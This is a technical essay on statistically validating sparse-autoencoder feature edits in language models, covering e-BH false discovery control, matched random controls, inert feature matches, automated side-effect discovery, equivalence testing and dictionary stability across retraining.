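The procedure controls the FDR no matter how the features depend on one another, which Benjamini–Hochberg does not guarantee for p-values. *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) gives the short reason. Each selected feature has $e_i \ge K/(k\alpha)$, so its share of the list, $1/k$, is at most $\alpha e_i/K$. Adding this up over the null features gives

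$$\text{FDR} \;\le\; \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{i\ \text{null}} \mathbb{E}[e_i] \;\le\; \alpha.$$

The first step holds for every dataset, and the second uses only the average of each e-value separately, so the calculation doesn't depend on correlations between them. This is an advantage for split and absorbed features, whose dependence nobody can describe exactly.

The drawback of e-BH is lower statistical power. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) reports that the procedure's actual FDR is often far below the target, so it misses features it could have selected. Converting existing p-values into e-values loses particularly large amounts of power. For example, one valid conversion that Wang and Ramdas give, $p^{-1/2} - 1$, turns a p-value of 0.0001 into an e-value of only 99. E-values are more useful when the researcher builds them directly from the ablations.

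Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, presented at ICML in 2026, does this for SAE features. According to the abstract, the method builds an e-process for each feature from paired runs with and without ablation, then applies e-BH. On an artificial task where the truth was known, it made no false discoveries in ten runs at a target of 5%, and it found features in proportion to the size of their effects. When tested on GPT-2 small completing sentences such as "John gave a drink to", it selected six of 89 candidates, five of which had published interpretations that fit the task. The abstract omits the outcome measure, the number of prompts and how Khera chose the candidates.

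Gaussian knockoffs, the method Enkhbayar used, selected none of the 89 on the same data. This may be only weak evidence about the quality of the features. With the cut-off formula Enkhbayar used, a target FDR of 5% requires at least 20 selections. If Khera used the same formula and only about six features mattered, knockoffs would probably have selected none, however strong those six were. Knockoffs also test whether a feature helps to predict the label, while Khera's test measures whether the model depends on it.

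Ablating features one at a time will also miss both members of a pair in which either feature alone is enough to produce the behavior. The same e-process can test a group of features, with $D_t$ recording the result of ablating all of them together.

*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) confirms that e-BH controls the FDR at any stopping time that depends on the data. But each bet must be fair given everything the researcher has already seen, including the results for other features. If a researcher tests a second feature on prompt 40 because ablating the first stopped the behavior there, the second bet is unfair, since the researcher has picked a prompt on which the model's behavior is easily changed.

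*Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide, 2025) shows that more data can also remove a feature from the list. With two candidates and a target of 5%, selecting both requires each e-value to be at least 20, so e-values of 25 and 25 select both. If further prompts move them to 15 and 30, neither is selected, because 15 is below 20 and selecting only one feature requires an e-value of at least 40. The researcher can't avoid this by using each feature's highest e-value so far, because that can push the FDR above the target. In one constructed example, it raised the FDR to about 1.08 times the target.

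Tavyrikov and colleagues correct this by shrinking the highest value $M$, for instance to $\sqrt{M} - 1$. With six selections from 89 candidates, a feature's value would then have to reach about 89,000 instead of 297. A lower value is enough if researchers decide before each new prompt whether to continue testing a feature, and keep its last value after stopping.

### Controls that match the edit

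Editing the chosen set could still have a large effect simply because any edit disturbs the model. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* tested for this with control sets. For each task, it selected features that were active on at least 90% of examples and met a similar condition across groups of related prompts. This rule used no control texts, so it could easily have picked features that are active on nearly any text.

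They ablated all the features in each chosen set together at the last token of the prompt. For comparison, they ablated 20 random sets of the same size, matched to the chosen features on prevalence and average strength. They tested only examples that the unedited model answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100% and any disturbance could only lower it. The random sets are therefore essential for judging whether a drop in accuracy is specific to the chosen features.

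| Task and type of SAE | Features ablated | Accuracy, chosen set | Accuracy, matched random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label from trigger words, TopK | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Rules about invented categories, Matryoshka | 20 | 17.9% | 92.1% |
| Translation of single words, ReLU | 27 | 89.9% | 98.7% |
| Copying from a repeated sequence, ReLU | 5 | 95.7% | 98.3% |

The chosen sets lowered accuracy by more than the average control set in all 12 combinations of task and SAE. Ablating equally active features accounts for about 6 of the 82 points lost in the first row and 1.7 of the 4.3 lost in the last. Because these results are for whole sets, they do not establish that every feature in a set is necessary.

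The researchers used a t-test to compare the chosen set with the average of the 20 control sets. With enough control sets, this test becomes significant even if the chosen set is only slightly worse than average and many random sets do just as much damage. The chosen set's rank among the controls is more useful. With 20 controls, the smallest possible p-value from ranks is 1/21, or about 0.05, so a strict cut-off needs hundreds of control sets. This limit hardly matters for the nine features, whose result is almost 19 standard deviations below the control average.

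Control features that match the chosen ones in prevalence and strength can still produce an edit of a different total size. For example, nine directions at strength 1 add up to a change of length 3 if they are perpendicular and 9 if they are identical. Features chosen for one behavior are more likely than random features to fire together and point the same way, so controls should also match the length of the combined change. For a clamp, the random-direction control by Farrell and colleagues is also worth repeating.

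Matched controls also provide a baseline for a selection rule's success rate. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* linked features in two small language models to the next token that was most over-represented where each feature fired. It counted a link as supported if ablating the feature harmed prediction of that token significantly more than prediction elsewhere. Across 405 pairs, 45% of the selected features passed this test, compared with 0.5% of controls with similar activity. About 2.5% of the controls should have passed by chance if they had no effect, so the test was not too lenient. Association was clearly informative, but more than half of the features it selected did not pass. Some of those may have had an effect too small to detect, or a duplicate feature that compensated for the ablation.

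### A matching direction on a feature that never fires

Some selection rules use only a feature's direction, for example by choosing the features closest to a probe. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) tested how this can fail in a toy model that compresses 32 known features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal trained SAEs on the model and counted a known feature as recovered if some SAE feature's direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it. Bal then presented each known feature alone 500 times and ablated the matching SAE feature.

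In a well-trained SAE, all 22 known features had matches that passed the geometric check, a cosine similarity threshold of 0.90. Two of those matches had similarities above 0.999 but never fired, so ablating them did nothing. In a deliberately poor SAE, 3 of 18 recovered features had inert matches. The paper's abstract gives a figure of up to 77%, which comes from an earlier run where 17 of all 22 best matches in the poor SAE were inert. Only one of those 17 had passed the geometric check.

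The two matches were perfect but inert because the toy model had stored two features as opposite ends of one axis, and the SAE had learned one direction for both. The check ignores the sign of the similarity, so that direction matched both features. But the encoder outputs only positive activations, so the SAE feature fired for one end of the axis and never for the other.

Steering along the axis with the correct sign still controlled the feature at the silent end, and changed it 143 to 310 times as much as it changed the other features on average. So another edit may still work when zero-ablation does nothing. Farrell and colleagues also found this when a negative clamp worked where zero-ablation had failed. Here, though, a clamp that acts only where the feature is active would also fail.

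Bal also checked 83 concepts in a published SAE for GPT-2 small. Only seven passed the geometric check, and one of those was inert, but seven is too few to estimate how often this happens. A few SAE features were the closest match for dozens of unrelated concepts. Before ablating a feature chosen by its direction, an editor should count how often it fires on the target prompts, which takes no extra runs if the activations are already in the table.

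### Searching for side effects

An edit that removes the behavior can change the model in ways nobody thought to measure. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, describe a method that first generates candidate side effects and then tests them:

1. Group a large collection of prompts by subject, and have the original and edited models answer all of them.
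2. Divide each group's prompts into two parts, with all answers to one prompt in the same part.
3. Show a language model 20 answers from each model in the first part, and have it describe how they differ.
4. Have a second language model read answers from the other part, without knowing their source, and score how well each fits the description of one model or the other.
5. Test whether the scores separate the two models, and apply Benjamini–Hochberg at the 5% level to all the descriptions.

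In an optional step, after every ten provisional findings, the method summarizes the themes so far and directs the first language model to look for something else. The number of tests is still growing at that stage, so Pope and colleagues use SAFFRON, an online procedure that controls the FDR as hypotheses arrive one at a time. It uses its error budget on promising tests. The final results still depend on Benjamini–Hochberg.

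To check the method, the researchers gave a hidden persona, such as a supporter of gun rights, to one of two identical models. In all four runs for each of 36 personas, at least one confirmed description identified the persona from prompts on other subjects. They then applied the method to three real changes to models. The table gives the average number of confirmed differences over three runs.

| Change to the model | Statements about values and personality (135 tested) | Sentence completions (50 tested) | Common misconceptions (15 tested) |
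|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

One factual edit changed the city where a person died to Tirana, the capital of Albania. The edited model then unexpectedly drifted into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures. A standard yes-or-no test of the same model's values had shown almost no change. The model that had unlearned Harry Potter completed sentences about real people and subjects more vaguely and less accurately.

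None of the three changes was an SAE edit, but the method would also work for an SAE edit because it needs only the two models' answers. It examines typical answers, so it can miss rare failures. Its results also depend on the prompts. The unlearned model had no confirmed differences on one collection of prompts and ten on another.

### Showing that damage is small

Unlearning may have changed the model's values despite the zero in the table. Pope and colleagues used 400 judgments per description for this model. By their formula, if only one of the 135 descriptions reflects a real difference, its AUC must be at least about 0.62 for that sample to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The differences they confirmed in the sentence completions had an average AUC of 0.59, so the test could easily have missed damage of the same size to the model's values.

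Correcting for multiple tests makes this worse. A strict correction protects ordinary knowledge from needless edits during feature selection, but it makes a harmful edit more likely to pass when the same correction is applied to tests for damage.

Suppose an editor tests a model's knowledge of ordinary biology with 200 questions. After the edit, 15 previously right answers are wrong and 9 previously wrong answers are right. Accuracy has fallen by 3 points, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.3. The editor might then report no significant damage, but almost any edit would pass this test with only 20 questions. Even with 200, the 90% confidence interval runs from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 1, so the data are compatible with serious damage.

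An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof, like the reversed test in DESeq2. The editor first sets a margin, the largest acceptable change, such as 2 points, and then has to reject the hypothesis that the true change is at least that large. At the 5% level, the edit passes if the whole 90% interval lies between −2 and +2 points. If only losses matter, the editor checks only one end of the interval, which makes it a non-inferiority test. For refusals, both ends matter because the model could become too strict or too lax.

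In the example, the edit fails with a margin of 2 points and also with one of 5. A larger sample could change this if the true loss is small. If the edit changes a share $q$ of answers, in both directions equally, the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of $\delta$ is

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\,q}{\delta^2}.$$

If 12% of answers change, the test needs about 1,900 questions for a margin of 2 points and about 7,400 for a margin of 1 point. An edit that changes fewer answers needs fewer questions, which is another advantage of editing a small set.

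The margin must come from the purpose of the edit, not from the results. Ashuach and colleagues measured a 2.7-point loss in ordinary biology on Llama-3.1-8B. The edit could pass with a margin of 5 points but would fail with a margin of 1 point.

An editor who requires every equivalence test to pass does not need to correct for multiple testing. An edit that is harmful on any one subject has at most a 5% chance of passing them all. The difficulty is again low power, because a harmless edit with an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent tests has only an 11% chance of passing all ten.

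Asiaee's method makes such tests sequential. The researcher states a threshold, updates a confidence bound after every prompt, and stops once the bound crosses the threshold. One experiment tested whether 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small recover at least 90% of the model's performance on a task when restored in a corrupted run. Bounds based on betting, like the e-process above, confirmed this after 102 prompts, while a simpler bound that ignores the variance of the results needed 1,875. A researcher could use the same procedure to confirm that an edit spoils fewer than 2% of previously correct answers.

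Such a guarantee covers only the kinds of tests the researcher sampled. Asiaee compared a pruned image classifier with the original while swapping internal values between images. The two agreed 99% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. Similarly, passing an equivalence test on history questions does not guarantee equivalence on virology questions.

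### Whether the selection survives retraining

Training an SAE starts from random numbers, and a second run on the same data can produce a different dictionary. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that unlearning with SAEs takes for granted that the selected features are stable. They measure stability by pairing the features of two dictionaries one to one, so that their directions agree as closely as possible:

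$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{M} \sum_{(i,j) \in M} \bigl|\cos(d_i, d'_j)\bigr|,$$

where $n$ is the number of features in each dictionary and $M$ is a way of pairing them. Identical dictionaries score 1, even if their features are in a different order.

Earlier work that Song and colleagues cite found that as few as 30% of features were shared between runs of standard SAEs. At that rate, if the features selected for editing were typical, only about three in ten would have a counterpart after retraining. TopK SAEs did much better, with a score of about 0.80 on language model activations. Song and colleagues prove that the dictionary is unique under certain conditions, including perfect reconstruction, which real SAEs don't achieve.

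An average similarity of 0.80 could mean that every feature has a similarity of 0.8, or that three quarters match perfectly while the rest have a similarity of 0.2. Consistency also varied with how often features fire, so an editor should look up each selected feature, especially the rare ones. The formula ignores signs and compares only directions, so it would count the silent end of Bal's axis as a perfect match. Comparing the prompts on which the two features fire would reveal the difference.

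An edit that passed its held-out tests still works even if another SAE would divide the same concept differently. Retraining the SAE matters more to anyone who claims that these particular features are responsible for the behavior, or who plans to switch SAEs. The best check is to repeat the whole selection with a second SAE and compare the two edits on the same held-out prompts. The two edits may share few features and still have nearly the same effect, because one SAE may use three features where the other uses eight. If the second edit doesn't remove the behavior, the first selection probably depended on how one training run happened to divide the model's activations.
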